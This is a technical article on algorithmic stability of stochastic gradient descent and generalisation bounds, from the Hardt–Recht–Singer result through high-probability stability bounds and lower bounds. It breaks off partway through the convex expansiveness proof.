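# Algorithmic stability of stochastic gradient descent and generalisation: the Hardt, Recht and Singer result and its extensions to non-convex and decentralised training

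## Stochastic gradient descent and the generalisation gap

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to train a machine-learning model. It adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, each using one training example or a small batch picked at random. The goal is a model that does well on new data, but one that scores perfectly on its training set can still fail to do so. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, gave a reason why SGD often avoids this. If training is short, no single example can move the parameters far, and a model that barely depends on any one example should do about as well on new data as on its training data. Their argument relies on algorithmic stability, which is how little the result of training changes when one training example changes. Later work has tried to extend the argument to neural networks and to training spread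 across many machines.

### Loss, risk and the gap

Write w for the parameters of a model (the weights, in a neural network) and z for one example, such as a photograph with its label. The loss f(w; z) is a number measuring how badly the model with parameters w does on z. Examples come from some unknown distribution, and the training set S holds n independent draws from it. Two averages follow:

- The empirical risk, R_S(w) = (1/n) Σ f(w; zᵢ), is the average loss on the n training examples.
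- The population risk, R(w), is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution.

Only the empirical risk can be computed, so practitioners estimate the population risk from test examples held out of training. The generalisation gap is the trained model's population risk minus its empirical risk. Hardt and colleagues subtract in the other order, which changes little because they bound the absolute value. The excess risk is the trained model's population risk minus the lowest population risk that any parameters achieve.

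A small example shows the difference between the generalisation gap and the excess risk. Let z be 0 or 4 with equal chance, let the model be a single number w that guesses z, and let the loss be ½(w − z)². The best possible guess is 2, with a population risk of 2. Suppose the three training examples are 4, 4 and 0. Their mean, 2.67, minimises the empirical risk at 1.78, but its population risk is 2.22. The generalisation gap is therefore 0.44 and the excess risk is 0.22. The empirical risk is lower than the population risk here because w was fitted to the same examples used to measure it.

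### The update and the order of the examples

One step of SGD takes an example z and replaces w by

w − α ∇f(w; z).

The gradient ∇f(w; z) points in the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of that rise. The step size, or learning rate, is α. In the toy case the gradient is w − z. Starting from w = 0 with α = 0.1, a first example z = 4 moves w to 0.4, and a second example z = 0 moves it back to 0.36.

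An epoch is one pass over the training set. For example, Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, train small networks on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. With batches of 128, an epoch is 391 updates, and their limit of 100 epochs is about 39,000 updates.

Stochastic gradient descent can choose examples by sampling with replacement or by shuffling the training set and going through it in order. Sampling with replacement draws each example independently from all n, so after n draws about 37% of a large training set has not been used. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, distinguishes a new shuffle every epoch (random reshuffling), one shuffle reused in every epoch, and a fixed order with no randomness. Practitioners mostly shuffle, but theorists have mostly analysed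 sampling with replacement because it is easier to analyse when every gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the empirical risk. Shuffling makes the steps depend on one another, as *Random Shuffling Beats SGD Only After Many Epochs on Ill-Conditioned Problems* (2021) explains.

The mismatch between sampling with replacement and random reshuffling now looks fairly harmless for reaching a low training loss, at least in the convex case. Liu proved that on smooth convex losses random reshuffling is never slower than sampling with replacement, up to constant factors, at any reasonable step size and after any number of epochs. Earlier proofs needed steps roughly n times smaller. The stability results of Hardt and colleagues hold for sampling with replacement and for a single random order repeated in every epoch.

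### What the proofs assume about the loss

Proofs about SGD need some control over the shape of the loss as a function of w. The usual conditions are these.

A loss is convex if its graph never falls below any of its tangent lines: f(u) ≥ f(v) + ∇f(v)·(u − v) for all u and v. It is γ-strongly convex if it also curves upward by a minimum amount, so that the inequality still holds with (γ/2)‖u − v‖² added to the right-hand side. A loss is non-convex if the first inequality fails somewhere. A loss is L-Lipschitz if its gradient is never longer than L, so moving w a distance d changes the loss by at most Ld. It is β-smooth if moving w a distance d changes the gradient by at most βd.

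Lipschitz and smooth are easy to confuse. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) separates them with the first two functions below.

| Function of one variable | Lipschitz? | Smooth? | Convex? | Strongly convex? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absolute value of x | yes, L = 1 | no, the slope jumps at 0 | yes | no |
| x² | no, the slope 2x has no limit | yes, β = 2 | yes | yes, γ = 2 |
| log(1 + eˣ) | yes, L = 1 | yes, β = ¼ | yes | no |
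| sin x | yes, L = 1 | yes, β = 1 | no | no |

As in the second row, any function that is strongly convex on the whole line has unbounded slope, so Hardt and colleagues restrict w to a ball for such losses.

The loss of a neural network with more than one layer generally satisfies none of these conditions over the whole parameter space. For example, a network with two weights that predicts w₁w₂ when the right answer is 1 has loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². This loss is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint (0, 0). A convex function cannot rise between two of its minima, so the loss is not convex. Its slope in the direction of w₁, 2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₂, is unbounded, so it has no Lipschitz constant L. Its curvature in that direction, 2w₂², is also unbounded, so it has no smoothness constant β.

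The same problem arises in real networks and gets worse with depth. Mu and Klabjan (2026) prove in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* that, for a feedforward network with d layers, a polynomial of degree 2d − 2 in the size of the weights takes the place of β. The degree is 2 for two layers and 18 for ten. If training stays in a bounded region, the polynomial's maximum there can serve as β, though it may be enormous.

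Mu and Klabjan assume that the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, is smooth. The most common one, the ReLU, max(0, u), has a kink. Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, analyses a single unit that predicts max(0, wx + b) under squared loss. On one side of the line wx + b = 0 the gradient is exactly zero, and just across it the gradient is close to −y(x, 1), where y is the target. With x = y = 1, two parameter vectors 0.003 apart on either side of the line require a β of about 500. Halving the distance roughly doubles the required β, so β has no finite bound, and smoothness holds only where training does not cross such a line.

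These failures matter because the theory relies on both conditions. *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (Wang and Choromanska, 2025) tabulates generalisation bounds for SGD and its variants, all of which assume a loss that is both Lipschitz and smooth. For a network, the constants L and β are best read as describing the region that training visits.

### Why counting parameters says so little

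Classical learning theory bounds the generalisation gap using the size of the model class, the set of all models that the parameters can express. A rich class can fit anything, including chance patterns in the training sample, so good training performance is weak evidence of good performance on new data. On this view, a network with more parameters than training examples should generalise poorly.

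Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with no explicit penalty on complexity. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, but the test error kept falling as they added more units. This happened even after they randomly changed 5% of the labels.

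In November 2016, a few months after the stability paper, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues published *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained an image network with 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 per training image, on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. With the true labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. When they replaced every training label with a random one and kept the same network and training settings, training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance. The gap between training and test accuracy grew from 14 to 90 percentage points, so any bound that depends only on the network has to allow for a 90-point gap in both cases. Attri and Guth repeated the experiment this year with ensembles of 20 networks. The networks agreed on the random labels they had memorised but disagreed on unseen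 images, where they again scored near chance.

Classical bounds are too loose to be useful for a model of this size. If a computer stores each of those parameters in 32 bits, the class contains a finite number N of models, and a standard bound caps the gap in error rate, with high probability, at about √(ln N / 2n). Here ln N is about 36.6 million and n is 50,000, so the cap is about 19, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Finer classical measures do no better. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well the class can fit random ±1 labels, and Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that it can fit them almost perfectly.

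Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that this problem affects only bounds that depend on the size of the whole model class. One can instead assign each model h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, and replace ln N in the bound with ln 1/P(h). If models that compress to a small file get larger weights, and the trained network compresses well, the bound becomes informative. Wilson cites one such bound that, with 95% probability, limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%. Wilson also notes that large language models are often not overparameterised.

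Wilson goes further and doubts that the randomness of SGD is needed at all, citing experiments in which gradient descent on the full training set did nearly as well. These results challenge any explanation of generalisation that relies on SGD. Still, a compression bound applies to a finished model and does not explain what happens during training, which is what Hardt and colleagues studied.

### One pass in theory, many in practice

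Before 2016 there was already a good theory of SGD on new data, going back to Nemirovski and Yudin in the late 1970s and early 1980s. If every step uses a new example, the gradient on that example is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk. SGD then minimises the population risk directly, using noisy gradients, so the argument doesn't need to bound the generalisation gap. For convex losses, this gives an excess risk of order 1/√n after one pass over n examples.

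The one-pass argument fails on the second pass, because w already depends on every example and the gradients are no longer unbiased estimates of the population gradient. The guarantee itself can also fail. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) constructs non-smooth convex problems on which a single extra pass, at the step size that is ideal for the first, can cause severe overfitting.

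Most theory therefore covered only one pass over the data while practitioners made several, a mismatch that *Optimal Rates for Multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2016) also describes. There were partial exceptions. Rosasco and Villa had bounded the risk of several passes for least-squares problems. Bousquet and Elisseeff had proved in 2002 that certain regularised methods are stable, but their result applied to the exact minimiser of the training objective, which SGD rarely reaches.

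Training for many passes over the data is still normal. Hardt and colleagues ran up to 60 epochs on CIFAR-10. Even language model pretraining increasingly repeats its data as new text runs short. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that a second pass over a text corpus is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same quantity of new text. With the corpus fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

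### The 2016 claim

Hardt, Recht and Singer presented their result at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2016. They wrote that any model SGD trains "in a reasonable amount of time attains small generalization error". Their proof uses uniform stability, the largest expected change in loss when one training example is replaced. The number of steps can be proportional to n, the number of training examples, so SGD can use each example several times, and the bound on the generalisation gap still shrinks towards zero as n grows. For non-convex losses, this requires small, decreasing step sizes.

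The bound depends on the number of steps, their sizes, n, and the constants L and β, but not explicitly on the number of parameters. It avoids parameter counting more cleanly than the classical bounds did, although L and β are properties of the network and can grow with it. The bound holds on average over the draw of the training set and the random choices of SGD, so a particular run may have a larger gap.

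The stability result bounds only the generalisation gap. Population risk is empirical risk plus this gap, and a model can have a tiny gap because it does equally badly on training and test data. An untrained classifier, for example, gets about 10% of CIFAR-10 right on both the training set and the test set. Hardt and colleagues write that their paper "provides no guidance as to how to build a model" that trains stably and also reaches low training error. They prove that if SGD reduces the training error quickly, the model will do well on new data. Whether SGD does so depends on the network and the data.

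Hardt, Recht and Singer suggested, based on their theorem, trying many settings and keeping the one whose training error falls fastest. The theorem does not fully support this, because it gives only an upper bound on the generalisation gap, and a model that trains slowly may still generalise well.

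## Uniform stability and the proof that it bounds the generalisation gap

Hardt, Recht and Singer consider two training sets of the same size that differ in exactly one example. They train a model on each set with the same algorithm and ask how much the loss on a test point differs between the two models. The two sets are called neighbouring datasets, and the example at the position where they differ is called the changed example.

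### The definition

Write A(S) for the parameters that an algorithm A returns on the training set S. The algorithm may make random choices, as SGD does when it draws examples. Hardt and colleagues call A ε-uniformly stable if every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ satisfies

sup_z E_A[ f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z) ] ≤ ε.

The expectation E_A averages only over the algorithm's random choices. The supremum is then the largest value of this average difference over all test points z. The inequality must also hold for the worst-case pair of datasets, even if the data distribution would almost never produce that pair. Exchanging S and S′ shows that the average difference is also at least −ε.

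Uniform stability averages over the algorithm's randomness before taking the worst test point, so an algorithm can be stable even if replacing one training example greatly changes the result of a few runs. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and an algorithm picks one of its 100 training examples at random, memorises it and ignores the rest. Replacing an example matters only in the 1% of runs where the algorithm picks it. In those runs the loss on the replaced example may rise from 0 to 1, but the average change over all runs is 0.01, so ε = 0.01.

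The average of a difference equals the difference of the averages, so ε does not depend on whether the two runs share their random choices, and a proof can pair the runs in any convenient way. For SGD, the natural pairing has both runs draw the same positions in the same order, so they see identical examples except when they reach the one that differs between the two datasets.

Stability is sometimes defined by removing an example instead of replacing it, as in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026). If removing an example changes an algorithm's loss by at most ε, replacing one changes it by at most 2ε, because two neighbouring datasets become the same set of n − 1 examples once the example that differs is removed from each.

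### From leaving one out to uniform stability

The idea of stability predates the term. The earliest use known to Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (*Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, 2019) is from 1974, when Vapnik and Chervonenkis used it to bound the expected error of what is now called the hard-margin support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin.

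In 1979, Luc Devroye and Terry Wagner used stability to study the deleted estimate, now better known as the leave-one-out error. It is computed by training on all but one of the n examples, testing on the one left out, and averaging over all n choices. Their paper *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates* studied guarantees for this estimate that hold for any data distribution. Later that year, *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules* considered rules that classify a point by a vote of the training examples, with closer examples counting for more. Devroye and Wagner proved that the mean-square difference between the true error probability of such a rule and its deleted estimate is at most a constant divided by √n.

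The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new point the label of the closest training example. Deleting one example can change that label only if the example was the closest, which has probability 1/n on average. The rule's training error is zero, which is useless as an estimate of its population risk, but its deleted estimate is still meaningful. Bousquet and colleagues cite this case as evidence that stability can help with models that fit their training data perfectly.

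Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in *Stability and Generalization* (2002). The paper defines several notions of stability and derives bounds on the error from each. Its main examples are regularised methods, which add a penalty on complexity to the training loss.

Zhao (2026) gives a short proof of the typical result in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Suppose each loss is L-Lipschitz and γ-strongly convex, and the algorithm returns the exact minimiser of the empirical risk R_S on a dataset S. Let w and w′ be the minimisers on two neighbouring datasets S and S′, a distance d apart. Since w minimises R_S, moving from w to w′ raises R_S by at least (γ/2)d². But w′ minimises the empirical risk on S′, which differs from R_S in only one of n terms, so the rise is at most 2Ld/n. Therefore (γ/2)d² ≤ 2Ld/n, so d ≤ 4L/(γn). The loss at any test point then changes by at most 4L²/(γn).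 With L = 1, γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.004.

The proof covers only exact minimisers. Elisseeff and co-authors extended stability to randomised algorithms in 2005, but focused on random perturbations of the objective, such as training on resampled data. Hardt and colleagues adapted the theory to iterative algorithms.

### The proof

Theorem 2.2 of Hardt and colleagues states that if A is ε-uniformly stable, then

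| E[ R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S)) ] | ≤ ε,

where the expectation is over both the training set and the algorithm's random choices. The proof needs a second training set that the algorithm never receives as a whole. Draw S = (z₁, …, zₙ) and, independently, S′ = (z′₁, …, z′ₙ). Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′ᵢ, so that S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ are neighbouring datasets.

1. Write out the expected empirical risk. It is E[(1/n) Σ f(A(S); zᵢ)], and in every term the test point zᵢ belongs to the training set.
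2. Swap zᵢ and z′ᵢ. Both are independent draws from the same distribution, so the swap leaves the expectation unchanged. It turns S into S⁽ⁱ⁾ and zᵢ into z′ᵢ, so the expected empirical risk is also E[(1/n) Σ f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ)].
3. Write the expected population risk with the same test points. A(S) does not depend on z′ᵢ, so z′ᵢ is a new example for it. The expected population risk is therefore E[(1/n) Σ f(A(S); z′ᵢ)].
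4. Subtract. The expected generalisation gap is E[(1/n) Σ ( f(A(S); z′ᵢ) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ) )].
5. Apply stability. Fix S and S′. Each term of the sum compares the algorithm on two neighbouring datasets at one test point, so its average over the random choices lies between −ε and ε. So does the average of all the terms.

The proof's only assumption about the data is that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. It does not require the loss to be convex, smooth or bounded, and it does not involve the number of parameters.

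Step 5 requires the bound to hold at z′ᵢ, which is a training example for one of the two models, so stability at unrelated test points would not be enough. For example, replacing one training example changes the nearest-neighbour rule's prediction at an unrelated point with probability about 1/n, but the rule's loss on the replaced example can jump from 0 to 1. With noisy labels, the rule has zero training error but positive population risk, however large n is.

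Steps 1 to 4 are equalities, so the expected gap of any algorithm, stable or not, is exactly the average effect of replacing one training example, measured by the loss on the new example. This quantity is called on-average stability. Only step 5 loses information, because it replaces an average over datasets and test points with the worst case.

### A stable algorithm and an unstable one

Let the data be numbers in [0, 1], let the algorithm return their mean w, and let the loss be ½(w − z)². Replacing one number moves the mean by at most 1/n. The slope of the loss is at most 1 on this range, so the loss also moves by at most 1/n. The largest possible change in the loss is exactly 1/n − 1/(2n²), which occurs when one number changes from 0 to 1, all the others are 0, and the test point is 1. For n = 100, this gives ε = 0.00995.

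The expected gap for this algorithm is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the data. For fair coin flips (0 or 1), σ² is ¼, so at n = 100 the gap is 0.0025, while ε is 0.00995. No distribution on [0, 1] has a larger variance, so ε is at least 3.98 times the gap at this sample size. If the data are constant, the gap is zero and ε is unchanged.

A lookup table, by contrast, has ε = 1 for every n when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The table stores every training input with its label, returns the stored label for a stored input, and answers 0 otherwise. If a dataset contains some input once, with label 1, replacing that example raises the loss on it from 0 to 1. If the labels are coin flips and inputs never repeat, the table has empirical risk 0 and population risk ½, and more data do not shrink this gap.

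The gap can be small even when ε is 1. Suppose there are only 10 possible inputs, all equally likely, each with a fixed label. The chance that a given input is missing from 100 examples is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so the table is almost always right on new data. Its uniform stability is still 1, because the definition also covers datasets in which an input appears only once.

### Parameters, averages and privacy

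Several other conditions also limit the influence of a single example. They differ in what has to stay close and over which datasets.

| Condition | What stays close | Over which datasets | Relation to the expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | expected loss at every test point | every neighbouring pair | bounds it |
| On-average stability | expected loss at the changed example | average over the data distribution | equals it |
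| Parameter stability | the parameters | every neighbouring pair | bounds it, after multiplying by L |
| Differential privacy | the probability of every set of outputs | every neighbouring pair | bounds it if the loss is bounded |

Parameter stability, also called argument stability, requires the average distance between A(S) and A(S′) to be at most some ρ. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, this implies uniform stability with ε = Lρ. Hardt and colleagues prove their theorems by bounding the parameter distance and multiplying by L. Uniform stability does not imply parameter stability. For example, a two-weight network that predicts w₁w₂ makes the same prediction at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are 2.83 apart. An algorithm that switched between these two points when one example changed would have uniform stability with ε = 0 but poor parameter stability.

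Differential privacy is a standard for releasing results without exposing anyone in the data. An algorithm is (η, δ)-differentially private if P[A(S) ∈ U] ≤ e^η P[A(S′) ∈ U] + δ for all neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set U of outputs. If η = 0.1 and δ is negligible, an observer who tries to tell from the output which of the two datasets the algorithm received has false-alarm and miss rates that add up to at least 0.95, compared with 1 for pure guessing.

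Differential privacy implies uniform stability for losses between 0 and M. Applying the inequality to the set of outputs whose loss on z exceeds t, then integrating over t from 0 to M, shows that the expected losses differ by at most (e^η − 1 + δ)M, which is about 0.105M in the example. Stability does not imply privacy. The sample mean is 1/n-stable, but it is deterministic, so anyone who knows the other n − 1 numbers can recover the last one from the output. Zhao adds that parameter changes that do not affect the loss can break privacy while leaving stability intact.

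On-average stability matches the generalisation gap most closely, but computing it requires knowing the data distribution. It also doesn't immediately give a guarantee for a particular training set. On-average stability bounds for SGD came after Hardt, Recht and Singer's 2016 paper.

### From the average gap to a single training set

Theorem 2.2 bounds only the average gap over training sets, in which large gaps of opposite sign can cancel. A high-probability bound limits the gap on all but a fraction δ of training sets.

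Assume for now that the algorithm is deterministic, that its loss lies between 0 and M, and that the loss at any test point changes by at most ε between neighbouring datasets. Most papers on this problem write γ for ε. The bounds then have two parts. A sampling term of order M√(log(1/δ)/n) remains even if the algorithm ignores its data, because the average loss of a fixed model on n random examples fluctuates. A stability term accounts for the model's dependence on the training set, and researchers have been improving this term since 2002.

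Bousquet and Elisseeff derived the original stability term by bounding how much the gap changes when one example is replaced. The replacement changes the population risk by at most ε and the empirical risk by at most ε + M/n, since the losses on the shared examples move by at most ε and the changed example contributes at most M/n. The gap therefore moves by at most 2ε + M/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on functions of independent variables, the gap exceeds its mean by at most (2ε + M/n)√(n log(1/δ)/2) with probability at least 1 − δ. The stability term is of order ε√(n log(1/δ)), which is √n times larger than the bound on the expected gap.

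The extra factor is harmless if ε is of order 1/n, but it makes the bound useless if ε = 1/√n. With M = 1 and δ = 0.01, the stability part of the formula is then 3.03 for every n, although no gap can exceed 1. The expected gap, however, is still at most 1/√n, which is 0.0045 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

Iterative training easily reaches an ε of order 1/√n. The bound of Hardt and colleagues for convex losses grows with the sum of the step sizes, and n steps of size 1/√n give an ε of this order. Regularised minimisation also reaches it, because setting the penalty strength γ to 1/√n, a common compromise between stability and bias, turns the bound 4L²/(γn) into 4L²/√n.

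The count is pessimistic because replacing one example moves the population risk and the empirical risk in roughly the same way. The replacement shifts the loss function by up to ε everywhere. If that shift were unrelated to the other examples, its averages over the population and over the sample would typically differ by about ε/√n. Random fluctuations of this size, one for each of the n examples, would add up to about ε, with no factor of √n.

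Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, were the first to exploit this. They reduced the stability term to √(εM log(1/δ)), using techniques that grew out of differential privacy. They also proved that the mean square of the gap is of order ε² + M²/n, which fits the rough calculation above. In 2019 they improved the stability term to ε log n · log(n/δ). Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy improved this to ε log n · log(1/δ) and asked whether the remaining log n could be removed. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed it in August 2026, in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*.

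The table evaluates each stability term at ε = 1/√n, M = 1 and δ = 0.01, with all constant factors set to 1.

| Result | Stability term | n = 50,000 | n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | ε√(n log(1/δ)) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | √(εM log(1/δ)) | 0.14 | 0.021 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2019 | ε log n · log(n/δ) | 0.75 | 0.042 |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | ε log n · log(1/δ) | 0.22 | 0.0085 |
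| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | ε log(1/δ) | 0.021 | 0.00046 |

At 50,000 examples the 2018 term is still smaller than both of the 2019 terms, because the logarithms are large.

The constants also matter. The August result bounds the p-th moment of the gap, (E|gap|ᵖ)^(1/p), by 33pε + M√(2p/n). At ε = 1/√n, this gives a 99% guarantee of about 421/√n, which drops below 1 only when n exceeds roughly 178,000. A cruder argument gives a tighter bound at this confidence level. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026), a longer paper from November, shows that the root-mean-square gap is at most 2ε + √(4ε² + M²/(4n)), or about 4.06/√n in this case. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1% of training sets have a gap larger than ten times this bound, or 0.18 at n = 50,000. The logarithmic bound becomes tighter only when δ falls to about 1 in 60,000.

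### Where the log n came from

All the proofs since 2019 approximate the gap by an average of terms gᵢ, one for each training example zᵢ. Each gᵢ is the population risk minus the loss on zᵢ for a model trained with zᵢ replaced by a new example, averaged over that new example. The average of the gᵢ is within 2ε of the true gap. Each gᵢ has mean zero when the other examples are fixed, because zᵢ is then a fresh test point for the model. Replacing any other example changes gᵢ by at most 2ε, so the gᵢ are only weakly dependent on one another.

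Bousquet and colleagues grouped the examples into blocks of size 1, 2, 4 and so on up to n, and bounded the dependence that each doubling adds. Each of the log₂ n doublings (16 for 50,000 examples) contributes a term of order ε log(1/δ), so their sum includes a factor of log n.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen avoided the levels. In the August paper they first treated the case in which every example is a fair coin flip, where they could bound the whole sum in one step. To extend the result to arbitrary data, they paired each example with an independent copy and used a coin flip to choose which of the two enters the training set. The November paper uses a different proof that also covers vectors, so it also bounds the difference between population and empirical gradients.

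The November version also allows each example to have its own influence. If replacing the j-th example changes the loss by at most εⱼ, the bound depends on the root mean square of the εⱼ instead of the largest one. If one outlier among 10,000 examples has influence 0.5 and all the others have 0.001, the root mean square is 0.0051.

The sampling term also shrinks when the population risk R is small, because it depends on the variance of the loss on new data, which is at most R(M − R). At M = 1 and R = 0.01, the standard deviation of the loss is at most 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the worst case. If ε and R are both of order 1/n, the whole bound is of order 1/n at a fixed confidence level.

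### Why the remaining term has to stay

Liu and Lu showed in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) that some stable algorithms have a gap of order ε + M/√n with constant probability. This did not settle whether the log(1/δ) factor in the upper bound is necessary. Bousquet and colleagues had a matching example for sums of weakly dependent functions, but those functions took values of order nε, so they could not come from a learning algorithm with a bounded loss.

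Dewasurendra's *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (2026) settled this question in August for all large n, and a November paper by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved a version for every n. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen show that a single learning problem has a gap of at least (1/256)·min{M, εp + M√(p/n)} with probability at least e⁻ᵖ, for every p ≥ 1. With p = log(1/δ), this matches the upper bound up to constants.

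The construction is a deliberately bad learner. Each example is a long list of +1s and −1s, and in the population every position is +1 half the time. The algorithm counts how often each position is +1 in the training set. If a position is +1 in more than about three quarters of the training examples, the algorithm lowers its loss on all examples with +1 there, by ε/2 for every count above the threshold. This lowers the loss more on the training set than on new data. The list is long enough that at least one position has a reasonable chance of passing the threshold. The algorithm also memorises the training examples and lowers its loss by ε/8 on each of them.

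The lower bound means that a proof which uses only ε and M cannot give a better bound. It does not mean that SGD's gap is this large, because SGD does not behave like this learner. Dewasurendra concludes that a sharper guarantee for a particular optimiser has to use more information, such as the curvature of the loss, the data distribution or the algorithm's randomness.

Extra information of this kind does help with excess risk. For strongly convex Lipschitz losses, Shalev-Shwartz and co-authors showed in 2009 that the exact minimiser of the empirical risk has an expected excess risk of order L²/(γn). They left open whether this holds with high probability with only an extra factor of log(1/δ). Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy confirmed it up to a factor of log n in 2021, and the November paper removes that factor. For a projected subgradient method run for T steps, the same paper gives an excess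 risk of order (L²/γ)(log(1/δ)/n + 1/√T). The method therefore needs about n² steps for the 1/√T optimisation term to reach the 1/n rate.

### When the algorithm is random

The high-probability theorems above are for deterministic algorithms, and SGD is random. They can still be applied to the average loss E_A f(A(S); z), which is a deterministic function of S and z. Hardt and colleagues define stability by requiring that this average change by at most ε between neighbouring datasets. For most training sets, the gap averaged over the algorithm's random choices is therefore small. Individual runs may still have large gaps, because a gap of +0.3 in one run and −0.3 in another cancel in the average.

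A stronger condition requires the loss to change by at most ε for every fixed sequence of random choices. The algorithm can then be treated as deterministic once the sequence is fixed. SGD with shuffling plausibly satisfies this condition because it uses the changed example exactly once per epoch. Sampling with replacement can occasionally draw the changed example many times, so the loss can change far more for the worst sequence than on average.

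In 2023, Yuan and Li used an intermediate condition. Both runs use the same random choices, and the squared change in loss, averaged over those choices, must be at most ε². Then, for all but a fraction δ of training sets, the average absolute value of the gap over the random choices is of order ε log n · log(1/δ) plus the sampling term. Because the average is of absolute values, positive and negative gaps no longer cancel. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the log n and bounded the root mean square of the gap over the random choices, which is a stronger result. For such a training set, Chebyshev's inequality implies that at most 1% of runs have a gap above ten times the bound. To get exponentially small failure probabilities over the data and the random choices together, Yuan and Li had to add a bagging step, which changes the algorithm.

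Averaging squares also makes ε larger when large changes are rare. For the algorithm that memorises one of its 100 examples, the average change is 0.01 but the root mean square is 0.1. For SGD the difference is small once training lasts an epoch. In n draws with replacement, a run draws the changed example once on average, and the root mean square of the number of draws is about 1.41.

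## Convex losses: why two training runs stay close

Let δ be the distance between the parameters of two SGD runs that share a starting point, step sizes and random draws but train on neighbouring datasets, which differ in one example. δ is zero until the runs first reach the changed example. After that their parameters differ, so even a shared example can give them different gradients. Hardt and colleagues bound how fast δ can then grow. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, L times the average final δ bounds the uniform stability of SGD.

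### The growth recursion

One step of SGD is a function G that maps the current parameters to the next ones, G(w) = w − α∇f(w; z). Two numbers describe it:

- G is η-expansive if it multiplies the distance between any two parameter vectors by at most η. It is non-expansive if η = 1, and it contracts if η is below 1.
- G is σ-bounded if it moves every parameter vector by at most σ. A gradient step on an L-Lipschitz loss is αL-bounded.

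When both runs draw a shared example, they apply the same G, so δ becomes at most ηδ. When they draw the changed example, one run applies G and the other applies a different function G′. Each run moves by at most σ, so δ becomes at most δ + 2σ. If G contracts (η < 1), the bound improves to ηδ + 2σ, because applying G to both parameter vectors would leave them at most ηδ apart, and replacing G with G′ in one run moves that run's result by at most 2σ. Together, these bounds show that the new distance after drawing the changed example is at most min(η, 1)·δ + 2σ.

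A step on the changed example adds a limited amount to the distance between the two runs, while a step on a shared example multiplies the distance by at most η. Nearly all steps use a shared example, so the value of η matters most. Smoothness alone gives η = 1 + αβ, because the gradients at two points a distance δ apart differ by at most βδ. With β = 1 and α = 0.01, η is 1.01, which compounds over 10,000 steps to a factor of more than 10⁴³. If the loss is also convex, η falls to 1, so steps on shared examples don't increase the distance.

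### Why a convex step never pushes the runs apart

For a single parameter w with the convex loss (β/2)w², a gradient step of size α multiplies the distance between two parameter values by |1 − αβ|, which is at most 1 when α ≤ 2/β. With β = 1, a step size of 0.5 halves the distance, a step size of 2 preserves it, and a step size of 2.5 multiplies it by 1.5. On the non-convex loss −(β/2)w², the factor is 1 + αβ, so any step moves the two points further apart.

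The same limit, α ≤ 2/β, holds for every convex β-smooth loss in any number of dimensions. The proof compares the gradients at two points v and w.

1. A step of size 1/β on a β-smooth function φ lowers φ by at least ‖∇φ‖²/(2β). So φ(v) is at least ‖∇φ(v)‖²/(2β) above the minimum of φ.
2. Apply this to φ(u) = f(u) − ∇f(w)·u. This function is convex and its gradient is zero at w, so w minimises it. Therefore φ(v) − φ(w) ≥ ‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖²/(2β).
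3. Exchange v and w, and add the two inequalities. The values of f cancel, which leaves (∇f(v) − ∇f(w))·(v − w) ≥ (1/β)‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖².
4. Expand the squared distance after the step: ‖G(v) − G(w)‖² = ‖v − w‖² − 2α(∇f(v) − ∇f(w))·(v − w) + α²‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖².
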